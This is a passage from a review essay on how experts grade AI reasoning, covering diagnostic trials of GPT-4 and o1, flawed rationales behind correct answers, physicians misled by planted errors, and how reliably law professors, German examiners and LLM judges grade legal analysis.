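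The rubric gave up to 1 point for each plausible diagnosis, and up to 2 points each for the findings for and against it. The best final diagnosis earned 2 points, the same as one fully correct next step. A wrong diagnosis among the three earned nothing, but graders did not penalize sensible reasoning about it. The score therefore mixes outcome and process grading, with most of the points for process.

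Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not, with an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it (confidence interval 2 to 30). The graders did not know who or what had written the answers, and their weighted kappa was 0.66.

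GPT-4's lead over unassisted physicians was larger here than on the Grey Matters cases, where it was about 7 points in the trial. If its advantage came mainly from being able to list unlimited items, its lead should have been smaller here. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one trial tested diagnosis and the other management. A model may also be better at filling in every box of a form, and a limit on length does not remove that kind of thoroughness.

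Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians benefited less from GPT-4 because the researchers had written a more careful prompt for the model working alone, but the trial did not test this. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, concludes more cautiously that a model's own accuracy does not show that doctors will do better with it.

Brodeur and colleagues gave the same six cases to o1-preview, which scored a median of 97%. Its estimated lead over the physicians was 20 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 41. allenlimd counts this among the experiments where the model's advantage was "small or absent" because the lead was not statistically significant, but six cases were too few to tell whether the advantage is large or nonexistent.

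The letter also treats the cannot-miss diagnoses from the R-IDEA cases as a measure of focused judgment, and o1-preview had no clear lead on them. But a longer list of diagnoses should include more of the dangerous ones, so if the model's advantage came mostly from listing more, it should have had a clear lead on this measure too.

Another of the experiments involved no lists, so writing more could not have helped. The model and 553 clinicians estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. For heart disease after a positive stress test, the reference range was 2% to 11%. The clinicians' median was 70% and o1-preview's was 10.9%. For a urinary infection after a positive test, the reference range was 0% to 8.3%, and o1-preview's median of 90% was even further off than the clinicians' 80%.

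### Seventy-six emergency patients

The paper's experiment with real patients is the best evidence against the objection. The researchers used the records of 76 cases from a Boston emergency department as they stood at three stages: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency physician had seen them, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, o1 (the full version of o1-preview) and two attending physicians each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other attendings scored each list on how close it came to the true diagnosis, without knowing its source. The percentages are the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

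| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is mostly outcome grading. A well-written explanation gets no credit if the diagnosis is wrong, and nobody could win by listing twenty diseases. The physicians and the model also worked on the same cases at the same stages and had the same graders.

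The grading still involved judgment. The two graders gave the same score to 54% of the lists, with a kappa of 0.51. Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful because the graders usually answered "can't tell" when asked whether a list came from a person or a model. One grader gave that answer 83.6% of the time and guessed correctly 15.2% of the time. If both figures are shares of all the lists, that grader was nearly always right when they guessed. The blinding was imperfect, but this affects too few lists to explain the whole lead at triage.

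o1's lead over Physician 1 shrank from about nine patients at triage to two at admission. allenlimd reads this as a sign that the model's advantage lies where information is scarce and long lists are most useful. The cap of five makes this less convincing. The lead could also have shrunk because test results make many diagnoses obvious, which leaves less room for anyone to stand out. Physician 2 was still about nine patients behind at admission, so the letter's description of o1 as "equivalent" at that stage fits only one of the two physicians well. The letter also says that o1 put the correct diagnosis at the top of its list 67.1% of the time at triage, when the figure counts a correct or very close diagnosis anywhere among the five.

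In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the paper's senior authors, says the models' diagnostic performance "is not just an artifact of the evaluation mechanisms like vignettes". The emergency results support his claim about diagnosis, at least against these two physicians. They do not support the 89% for management, because nobody in this experiment had to choose a test or a treatment. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, praised the paper to the Science Media Centre but similarly noted that the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to manage patients in real time.

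### Rubrics that subtract points

Replies can lose points as well as gain them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion a value between −10 and 10. An LLM judge decides which criteria a model's reply meets. For the man with the swollen knee, a physician might give 10 points for urging him to have the joint tested that day and deduct 8 for advising him to treat it as gout at home. The confident gout answer would lose points for its conclusion, which cannot happen on R-IDEA.

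Deductions still cover only what the checklist's author anticipated. A criterion that penalizes a whole-body scan, for example, won't penalize a needless genetic panel. The author could instead penalize any test that is unlikely to change the treatment, but then the grader has to decide which tests those are. The experts who scored patient management problems could not agree on the value of each step, and there is little reason to expect today's physicians to agree much more easily.

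A simpler improvement is to report completeness and restraint as separate scores. Readers can then see, for example, that a plan named nine useful steps and six needless tests, and nobody has to decide in advance how many needless tests cancel out a useful step. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a study plan from 2026, describes an automated evaluator that did something like this on 1,453 cases. It measured efficiency, factual accuracy and completeness, and its results showed that models often skipped critical steps.

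## Physicians checking the explanations behind right and wrong diagnoses

Physicians who read a model's explanation can catch a correct diagnosis that rests on a bad reason, which is the best argument for grading a model's reasoning in medicine. It is less clear what they should conclude when they find nothing wrong.

### Flaws behind right answers

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz in which each question shows a medical image and offers five answers. GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties first answered the questions in their own field. They then compared GPT-4V's responses with the journal's official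 answers and explanations, and marked each of the three parts as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

GPT-4V got 81.6% of the questions right, while the physicians got 77.8% without looking anything up and 95.2% when they could. Graded only on its answers, GPT-4V would be about level with unaided specialists. But the physicians found flaws in the rationales behind 35.5% of its right answers, or about 60 of 169.

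To see whether physicians agree about such flaws, the team had a second physician mark the 34 questions in general internal medicine.

| Part of the rationale | Flawed, among right answers | Kappa between two physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | 27.2% | 0.47 |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% | 0.56 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% | 0.70 |

The physicians agreed least about the image descriptions, which contained most of the flaws. The 35.5% figure is therefore rather uncertain, especially because only one physician marked each of the other 173 questions.

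The flaws also varied a lot in seriousness. In one response, GPT-4V counted three CT scans where there were two, which would rarely matter to a patient. In another, it picked the right cause of an abnormal pupil but gave no sound reason for ruling out a similar-looking condition with a very different cause. The second flaw is more worrying because the next patient might have the other condition. The marking guide also described incorrect reasoning as "leading to an incorrect conclusion", which left no good label for bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Some physicians may therefore have marked such reasoning as partially correct instead of incorrect.

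Physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also found more flaws. The rank correlation between the two was 0.917 across the nine specialties, and one physician found no flaws behind right answers. Each physician marked different questions, so differences between the specialties might explain some of this. But easier questions would probably help the physician score well and lead GPT-4V to make fewer mistakes, which would push the correlation the other way. It seems more likely that better physicians are better at spotting flaws, although nine physicians is a very small sample. If so, a model can get a better reasoning score simply because weaker physicians graded it.

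Doctors also sometimes pick the right option for the wrong reason, but Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' own explanations, so it is unclear whether 35.5% is high. The study's raters also had the official explanation to work from, which a doctor asking a model about a real patient does not have.

### Checking without the answer

In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024), Savage, Nayak and colleagues gave GPT-4 diagnostic questions from the US medical licensing exam without the answer options, and asked it to form a differential diagnosis and then choose from it. Two of the researchers, both attending physicians, read the first 100 rationales for false logic and medical inaccuracies. They did not see the questions, the official answers or whether GPT-4 had been right.

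Physicians found false logic in 65% of the rationales behind wrong answers and 18% of those behind right ones. This is good evidence that their judgments of reasoning can track whether the answer is correct. The method did not guarantee this result, whereas the scale that the rheumatologists used for the Spanish exam did.

The 65% represents only about 14 rationales, since about 22 of the 100 answers would have been wrong at GPT-4's overall accuracy. The paper reports a kappa of 0.98 for grading the answers but no agreement figure for finding false logic, which is surely harder. It also reports an average of 0.11 inaccuracies per right answer, which is impossible if 18% of right answers had at least one, unless the team counted the two differently.

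Physicians who can't see the question also can't tell which of its details the model left out. Suppose the man with the swollen knee had a steroid injection into the joint last week, which can introduce an infection, and the model never mentions the injection. A physician who reads only the rationale may notice that it doesn't mention infection, but can't know that it also omits the injection. Physicians with the full record would presumably catch more such omissions.

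### What a clean explanation is worth

These detection rates can be used to calculate how often an answer is wrong when a physician has found no fault in its rationale. GPT-4 was right on 78% of the exam questions with this prompt, but on only 34% of 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The table applies the same detection rates to 1,000 answers from each set.

| | Exam questions (78% right) | Harder cases (34% right) |
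|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no fault found | 220 × 0.35 = 77 | 660 × 0.35 = 231 |
| Right, no fault found | 780 × 0.82 = 640 | 340 × 0.82 = 279 |
| **Share wrong when no fault is found** | 77 / 717 = **11%** | 231 / 510 = **45%** |
| Wrong, fault found | 143 | 429 |
| Right, fault found | 140 | 61 |
| **Share wrong when a fault is found** | about **50%** | about **88%** |

Reading the rationale helps. On the easier exam questions, a clean rationale lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 22% to 11%. On the harder cases it lowers it from 66% to 45%, so a doctor who trusted every answer with a clean rationale would still be wrong almost half the time. A fault found in the rationale is weak evidence of a wrong answer on the exam questions, where rejecting every answer with a faulty rationale would discard about as many right answers as wrong ones.

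The 45% estimate depends on the detection rates being the same for harder cases as for exam questions, but the two physicians did not check any rationales for the harder cases. The true figure would be higher if errors about rare diseases are more difficult to spot, or lower if GPT-4 made more glaring mistakes on those cases. Even if the detection rates do apply, the small number of wrong answers leaves a lot of uncertainty. A 95% interval for the 65% detection rate runs from roughly 43% to 80%, which gives a range of 6% to 16% for the 11% estimate and 32% to 57% for the 45% estimate.

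Savage and colleagues describe rationales as a way for doctors to judge whether to trust an answer, but they say that a sound rationale doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Changing the style of reasoning

The study mainly tested whether GPT-4 would diagnose better if it reasoned in the ways doctors learn to. GPT-4 got 76% of the exam questions right with ordinary step-by-step prompting. It got 77% with intuitive reasoning, which matches symptoms to diseases, and 78% with either a differential diagnosis or analytic reasoning, which works through the biology. It got 72% with Bayesian reasoning, which updates the probability of a disease with each finding. None of these differences was statistically significant. The older GPT-3.5 fell from 46% to 40% with analytic reasoning and to 38% with a differential diagnosis.

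So GPT-4 could write in any of these styles without much change in how often it was right. It may already have been doing as well as it could with the information in the questions. Savage and colleagues also suggest that it may reason differently from doctors, or may settle on an answer and then write an explanation in the requested style. Their results can't separate these possibilities, but they do suggest that a physician should not think more highly of an answer just because it contains a differential diagnosis or a series of probabilities.

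The prompts show how easily the form of an argument can hide a mistake. To demonstrate Bayesian reasoning, the team included a sample answer about Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack. The probability starts at 0.01% and rises to 5% and then 10% as the sample adds findings. The final probability of 55% is for a heart attack, yet the sample concludes that the patient has Dressler syndrome. This is probably a slip of wording. But although the numbers make the sample look like a Bayesian calculation, it omits how common each finding is in patients with and without the disease, which such a calculation needs.

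### Explanations from newer models

Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which are now several generations old, but some still seem to give bad reasons for right answers. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026), four models looked for missing drugs in 100 fictional cases of kidney disease. For two of the three drug classes, every model caught 97% to 100% of the omissions. The researchers also recorded materially wrong or unsupported claims, such as an invented guideline threshold. DeepSeek R1, the oldest of the four, made such claims in 27% of cases and GPT-5.4 in none.

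The high detection rates are less impressive because the prompt stated the criteria for those two classes. The 27% may also be unfair to DeepSeek R1, since it includes cautious thresholds that some doctors would defend. The two kidney specialists agreed perfectly on a sample of the answers, but they could see the answer labels and checked only the recommendations, not the reasoning.

When a newer model gets a diagnosis wrong, physicians may still approve of its reasoning. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on 200 confirmed cases of blistering mouth disease. Two specialists rated the reasoning as poor, acceptable or good. Claude got 16 cases wrong, but the specialists rated none of its responses poor. Gemini got 28 wrong and received four poor ratings, so the specialists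 rated the reasoning behind at least 24 of its wrong answers acceptable or good.

This may be fair, because in most of the errors the models confused two diseases that look alike in the mouth, and they did not get the tissue tests that would tell them apart. A good doctor with the same photographs might have reasoned the same way and also been wrong. But a reader could not use a poor rating to find Claude's errors. Claude's stated confidence was much more useful for that. Claude reported low confidence in 18 cases, and going by the accuracy figures for each confidence level, those cases included 14 of its 16 errors.

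The five physiotherapists who rated reasoning about back pain in *Intelligence without intuition* barely agreed on which explanations were better. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.00 for conceptual reasoning and 0.12 across all the qualities they rated. Both figures may be low partly because nearly all the scores were high. Still, averaging the five experts' scores would not have produced a usable ranking of the answers.

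### Grading one step at a time

A more exact method is to check whether the rationale includes each necessary step. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, did this for MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians wrote out the reasoning for each question in steps, and a third settled disagreements. A model's score is the fraction of necessary steps that its rationale covers. For the swollen knee, the steps might be that a single hot joint with fever suggests infection, that gout can look the same, that a fluid sample can tell them apart, and that the doctor should take the sample before starting treatment. A rationale that covers three of the four would score 0.75.

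Medical experts scored the reasoning of 12 models this way. MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model from Google, had the highest reasoning score, 0.759, although it answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly, 69.2%, but had a lower reasoning score. Across the models, the correlation between the experts' reasoning scores and accuracy averaged 0.44.

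Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning, because a wrong answer can contain several sound steps and a right answer can come from flawed reasoning. Both happen, but MedGemma gets so many more questions wrong than o3 that it would be odd to conclude it reasons better. Like most of the medical checklists, the score doesn't deduct points for false steps, so the team would need to count those too to find out how much they matter.

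The benchmark also shows how much a grader depends on a reference. When an LLM judge had the physicians' steps, its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.68 to 0.87. Without the steps, the correlation was at most 0.27, and the judge gave every model a high average score, between 0.82 and 0.91. Even with the steps, the judge made mistakes, in one case giving credit for an idea that the model had considered and then rejected.

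### When doctors act on wrong advice

Raters look for faults because that is their task. A doctor who uses a model at work mainly wants to know what is wrong with the patient, and may read the explanation less critically. Several recent experiments tested what happens when the advice is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

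Physicians who got the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians' top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include three cases where both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap between them on the other three was about 28 points.

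The trial had no group without AI, so some of that loss may come from missing out on correct help rather than from being misled by the errors. It also can't show whether the explanations made the wrong diagnoses more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by randomly assigning 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The 20 cases came from the same Image Challenge that Jin and colleagues used, but without the answer options.

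| Advice from GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy over no advice | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |

Step-by-step explanations clearly helped overall. Spitzer and colleagues think they helped by letting radiologists see where the model went wrong. That fits the comparison with the list of five diagnoses, but not the comparison with a bare diagnosis, because radiologists given a bare diagnosis followed wrong advice about as often as those given step-by-step explanations. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), which accounts for some of the gain. An advantage remained after the researchers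 adjusted for this.

The radiologists also paid surprisingly little attention to whether the step-by-step reasoning was correct. When GPT-4 had the right diagnosis, they gave the same diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was flawed. Many of them may have reached the diagnosis on their own, and so had no reason to care about the explanation. But flaws of the kind that Jin and colleagues found behind right answers evidently did not make them less likely to agree with the diagnosis.

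References can be persuasive in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians first answered questions alone. They then saw the system's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

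When the physicians had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions where the physicians saw support may also have been the ones where they were least sure. Trusting a supported answer was usually sensible, because the system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. But as with clean rationales, the errors that remained looked well supported, and the physicians usually accepted them.

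Another study suggests that physicians can be less easily misled than this. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on skin disease with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of the study, reports that when the advice was wrong and came with a fluent explanation, lay people's accuracy fell by about 21%, while the physicians' held steady. But physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making up their own minds.

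That is a reason for raters to answer a question themselves before they read the model's explanation, as the nine physicians who checked GPT-4V did. Warnings may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The help came from a second opinion on whether the advice was right, so the physicians did not have to find the error in the explanation by themselves.

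## How far lawyers agree when they grade legal analysis

Two candidates in a law exam can reach opposite conclusions and both deserve a good grade, so lawyers grade mainly the argument. Researchers can therefore rarely check these grades against a correct answer, as they often can in medicine by comparing ratings with a confirmed diagnosis. The easiest check is whether other lawyers would give the same grades.

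### Why a different answer can be right

Suppose an exam question is whether a customer who slipped on a wet supermarket floor can claim damages. The store had put up a warning sign, but a pillar partly hid it, and the customer was looking at her phone. According to the model solution, the store was careless, but the damages might be reduced because of the phone. One candidate argues that a careful customer would have seen the sign, so the store owes nothing. Outcome grading against the model solution would give this candidate no credit, although a court might well agree with the argument.

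Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1991 that examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently, with weighty reasons. *SoK*, Sebastian Nagl's October 2026 review, explains that the rule protects only the result, so a weak argument for a defensible result can still get a low grade. Examiners also may not deduct points again for later steps that are wrong only because of an earlier error.

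The rule makes it hard to assign points. Suppose the store's carelessness is worth 4 points and the phone 6. The candidate who defended the sign never reaches the phone. Marking this answer out of 10 penalizes the candidate for a legitimate argument, but marking it out of 4 could give full marks for less than half of the work. Nagl thinks examiners have to settle such cases themselves.

According to *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal case solutions, graders check that candidates name the rule they are testing, define its terms, apply them to the facts and state the result. Applying the terms to the facts is the hardest step to grade, because fluent writing can hide its absence. If a store put a sign behind a pillar, for example, "The store owed its customers a duty of care, which it breached" sounds like analysis, but it doesn't explain what was wrong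 with putting the sign there.

### One professor and seventeen

For *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, Klein and Hart (1968) collected 80 student answers to the same contract law question from 16 law schools. Seventeen professors graded all of them on a five-point scale, without a scoring guide. Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17 professors' grades.

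These two figures describe the same amount of disagreement. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k graders when one grader has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For 17 professors, this is 17 × 0.58 / (1 + 16 × 0.58) = 9.86 / 10.28, or 0.96.

Averaging works because one professor's harshness on an answer tends to cancel another's generosity. If the variation in one professor's grades is divided into 100 parts, the professors share 58 of them, and the other 42 are personal to that professor or noise. Averaging 17 professors keeps the shared 58 but shrinks the other 42 to about 2.5. The shared parts are now 58 out of 60.5, which is again 0.96. With three professors the figure would be 0.81, and it takes seven to pass 0.9.

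Averaging can't remove a preference the professors share, because the 58 parts contain everything they have in common, including any liking for long answers. In the 1968 study, the average grade correlated at 0.56 with answer length. A typical single professor's grades would have correlated with length at only about 0.44, because personal noise would have obscured some of the connection. So averaging made the grades more reliable but also tied them more closely to length.

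Length may still be a sign of good work. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found that high grades went to students who wrote about the major issues and argued both sides, which takes space. A study of more than 5,000 first-year exam results at Brigham Young University, described in ABA Journal's *Legal Writing*, found no significant relationship between typing speed and grades. Fast typists can write more in the same time, so they should have had an advantage if professors simply rewarded length.

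Handwriting is harder to defend as a measure of legal skill. Klein and Hart found that its quality correlated at 0.25 with the average grade, and Linn and colleagues found that answers with poor handwriting and errors in composition tended to get low grades. Answers with legal jargon also tended to get high grades. Careful students may write neatly and know more terms, so these correlations don't prove that professors were grading form rather than substance. But a language model can easily write long answers full of jargon, whether or not its analysis of the case is sound.

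### What a point scheme changes

German graders disagree widely as well. In a 2024 study by Clemens Hufeld, 23 people graded 15 scripts from a mock exam for beginners, and each script received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass.

This figure makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is, because the gap between the highest and lowest grade grows with the number of graders. If the grades for each script roughly follow a bell curve, a gap of 6.47 among 15 graders means that two graders picked at random would differ by about 2 points. That fits the study's finding that 42% of the grades were within one point of the script's average. A 2-point difference still matters, because on the same assumption about one grader in five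 would fail a script with an average grade of 5.

A point scheme, which sets out what each part of the solution is worth, brings grades closer together. *SoK* reports a comparison by Michael Strecker and colleagues on a mock exam in German public law. The spread was 5.25 points among graders without a scheme and 2.94 among those with one. Even with a scheme, some graders are stricter than others, and other studies have found that graders interpret the same criteria differently.

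Closer agreement also doesn't guarantee better grading. If a scheme gives 4 points for finding that the supermarket was careless, the graders will agree more, partly because they will all penalize the candidate who defended the sign. A better scheme would give the points for a good argument about the sign, whichever side it takes. German courts treat a point scheme as an aid that examiners may depart from, so examiners can give credit for arguments that the scheme's author did not foresee.

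Some disagreement reflects a real difference of opinion. Akarajaradwong and Lertprasertphakorn (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, compared three Thai bar examiners with 26 LLM judges on 15 answers. On ten answers the grading rules settled how to mark, and all 29 graders gave similar scores. The other five answers reached the correct result but left out the decisive statute, and the rules did not cover how much to deduct for that. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

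Averaging the three examiners' scores would give about 5, which none of them thought right. None of the LLM judges gave the low scores. The three judges that the researchers studied more closely agreed with each other more than the examiners did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36), but they did so by all siding with the majority. The examiners' disagreement is also a problem for the view that a legal argument is good if competent lawyers accept it, since competent lawyers did not agree on what to accept in these five answers.

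### An LLM judge among human reviewers

The BenGER team tested whether an LLM judge could grade legal analysis about as well as a person. For each of 15 cases, they chose one solution written by a person, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing its source. The ICC for a single reviewer was 0.63, a little higher than for the American professors. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.84 for the average of three reviewers' grades.

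The LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail decisions matched theirs at a kappa of 0.60. The judge agreed with the reviewers about as well as another lawyer probably would have, since a fourth reviewer as reliable as the first three would have a correlation of roughly 0.73 with their average. An average is easier to match than one person's grades, so the gap between 0.76 and the correlation of 0.63 between individual reviewers doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a person.

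The judge differed from the reviewers most on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the reference solution. The second weakness matters more, because German law protects solutions that take a different route. According to *SoK*, nobody has tested an automatic grader on defensible alternatives to the reference solution.

### Fifty-one attorneys and three levels of quality

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers ranked answers well when they compared them in pairs but badly when they scored them with rubrics. The 30 tasks were typical of work at large American law firms, such as answering the arguments in an opponent's brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompt named six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, and set all six to the same level. Fifty-one lawyers, with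 a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. On each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with an expert-written rubric or compared the three answers in pairs.

The researchers pooled the judgments on each task and checked how well the pooled judgments matched the intended order. On this measure, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
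|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favored the intended better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The second row shows much weaker agreement with the intended answer than the first. An attorney comparing two answers favored the intended one only two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Pooling explains the difference between the rows, as it did with the 17 professors. Each pair of levels on a task had about 17 comparisons. If each comparison independently has a two-thirds chance of favoring the intended answer, the majority will favor it more than nine times in ten. The 0.908 therefore describes the combined view of many attorneys, and a team that asks one attorney to choose between two answers should expect much less agreement with the intended answer.

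The rubrics did badly partly because answers from two different levels got the same number of points in about three-quarters of the single-criterion comparisons. A different set of rubrics might have done better.

Because real answers have mixed strengths, Yang and colleagues later varied the levels within each answer, so that one could be excellent in precision but only intermediate in nuance. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded these answers, pairwise comparison kept a similar lead, matching the intended order 58% of the time, against 45% for rubrics. The team did not repeat this test with attorneys.

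Length is a more serious problem. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the intended better answer was also the longer one. So the researchers had 12 of the attorneys repeat 300 earlier comparisons, but replaced the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. The attorneys had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, but now preferred it only 43.7% of the time.

The original preference was 20.3 percentage points above chance. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for 13.3 of those points and everything else for 7.0, or about a third. That share is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval of 6% to 57%. The longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case the attorneys were right to prefer them. But the original result can't be taken as evidence that attorneys recognized better legal reasoning,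 because always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order almost perfectly.

Attorneys with at least 20 years of practice matched the intended order least often, in 55.7% of their comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Only seven attorneys were in the most senior group, so the difference may be due to chance. These attorneys may also have cared less about length, or had different ideas about what makes a good answer.

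The study didn't test whether either method detects legal error, because the intended order came from the prompt and not from a check of the law. If an attorney had noticed that an "excellent" answer misread a contract and chosen the "good" answer instead, the study would have counted that choice as a mistake. This may well have happened. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, which deduct points for invented facts, irrelevant material and other faults, it deducted an average of 1.9 points from intermediate answers, 2.3 from good ones and 3.0 from excellent ones. These deductions are a model's judgments, and longer answers have more room for faults, but the pattern suggests that the excellent answers weren't the most accurate. Planting errors in some of the answers, such as an irrelevant precedent, would directly test whether each method detects them.

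### The Polish appeals-board exam

An exam in Poland gives clearer evidence that experts can detect legal error. The National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership have two hours to write a judgment on a made-up case. To pass, they need at least 50 of 100 points and no "cardinal" (fundamental) errors. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the 2025 exam with access to a database of laws and earlier rulings. The official committee graded the models' judgments, and GPT-4o then graded them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

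| Committee's score / GPT-4o's score | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik (a Polish model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (30 points) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30 points) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Style and language (10 points) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100 points) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee found cardinal errors in all three judgments, so all three would have failed even with enough points to pass. Claude cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1 misidentified the legal issue, discussed a problem that wasn't in the case and supported its conclusions with unrelated rulings. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding.

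Claude's decision was largely correct but its reasoning was flawed, so grading only the outcome would have given it too much credit. This is good evidence for having experts grade the reasoning, and it resembles what physicians found with GPT-4V, which gave flawed rationales for correct diagnoses.

The rubric included a criterion for whether the judgment used laws that exist and apply to the case, so the rubric was not at fault for the high scores. GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 of 30 points on that criterion. Its scores were closest to the committee's on style, at least for the two stronger judgments. Where grading required checking the law, GPT-4o seems to have accepted text that looked like legal reasoning.

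The study is small, with three judgments on a single case, and Karp and colleagues don't report each committee member's scores, so readers can't tell how far the members agreed. The members graded the models' work after the real candidates had finished, so they probably knew it came from AI and may have graded it more strictly. GPT-4o is also an old model. *SoK* describes a more favorable test on four American law-school finals, where GPT-5 graded with the professor's rubric and its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93.

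However, a judge's scores can correlate highly with the experts' even when it passes every candidate they would fail, as in the Polish case. GPT-4o's three totals have a correlation of about 0.80 with the committee's, because both scored Bielik well below the others relative to their own range of scores. With only three judgments, that correlation means very little.

The committee's first reading was less reliable than its final grades. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to its members, and that the errors became clear only when they looked more closely. One remark about GPT-4.1's judgment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* typically spent less than two minutes on a comparison, which is very little time to read two legal documents carefully.

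## Law professors who preferred AI answers to their colleagues'

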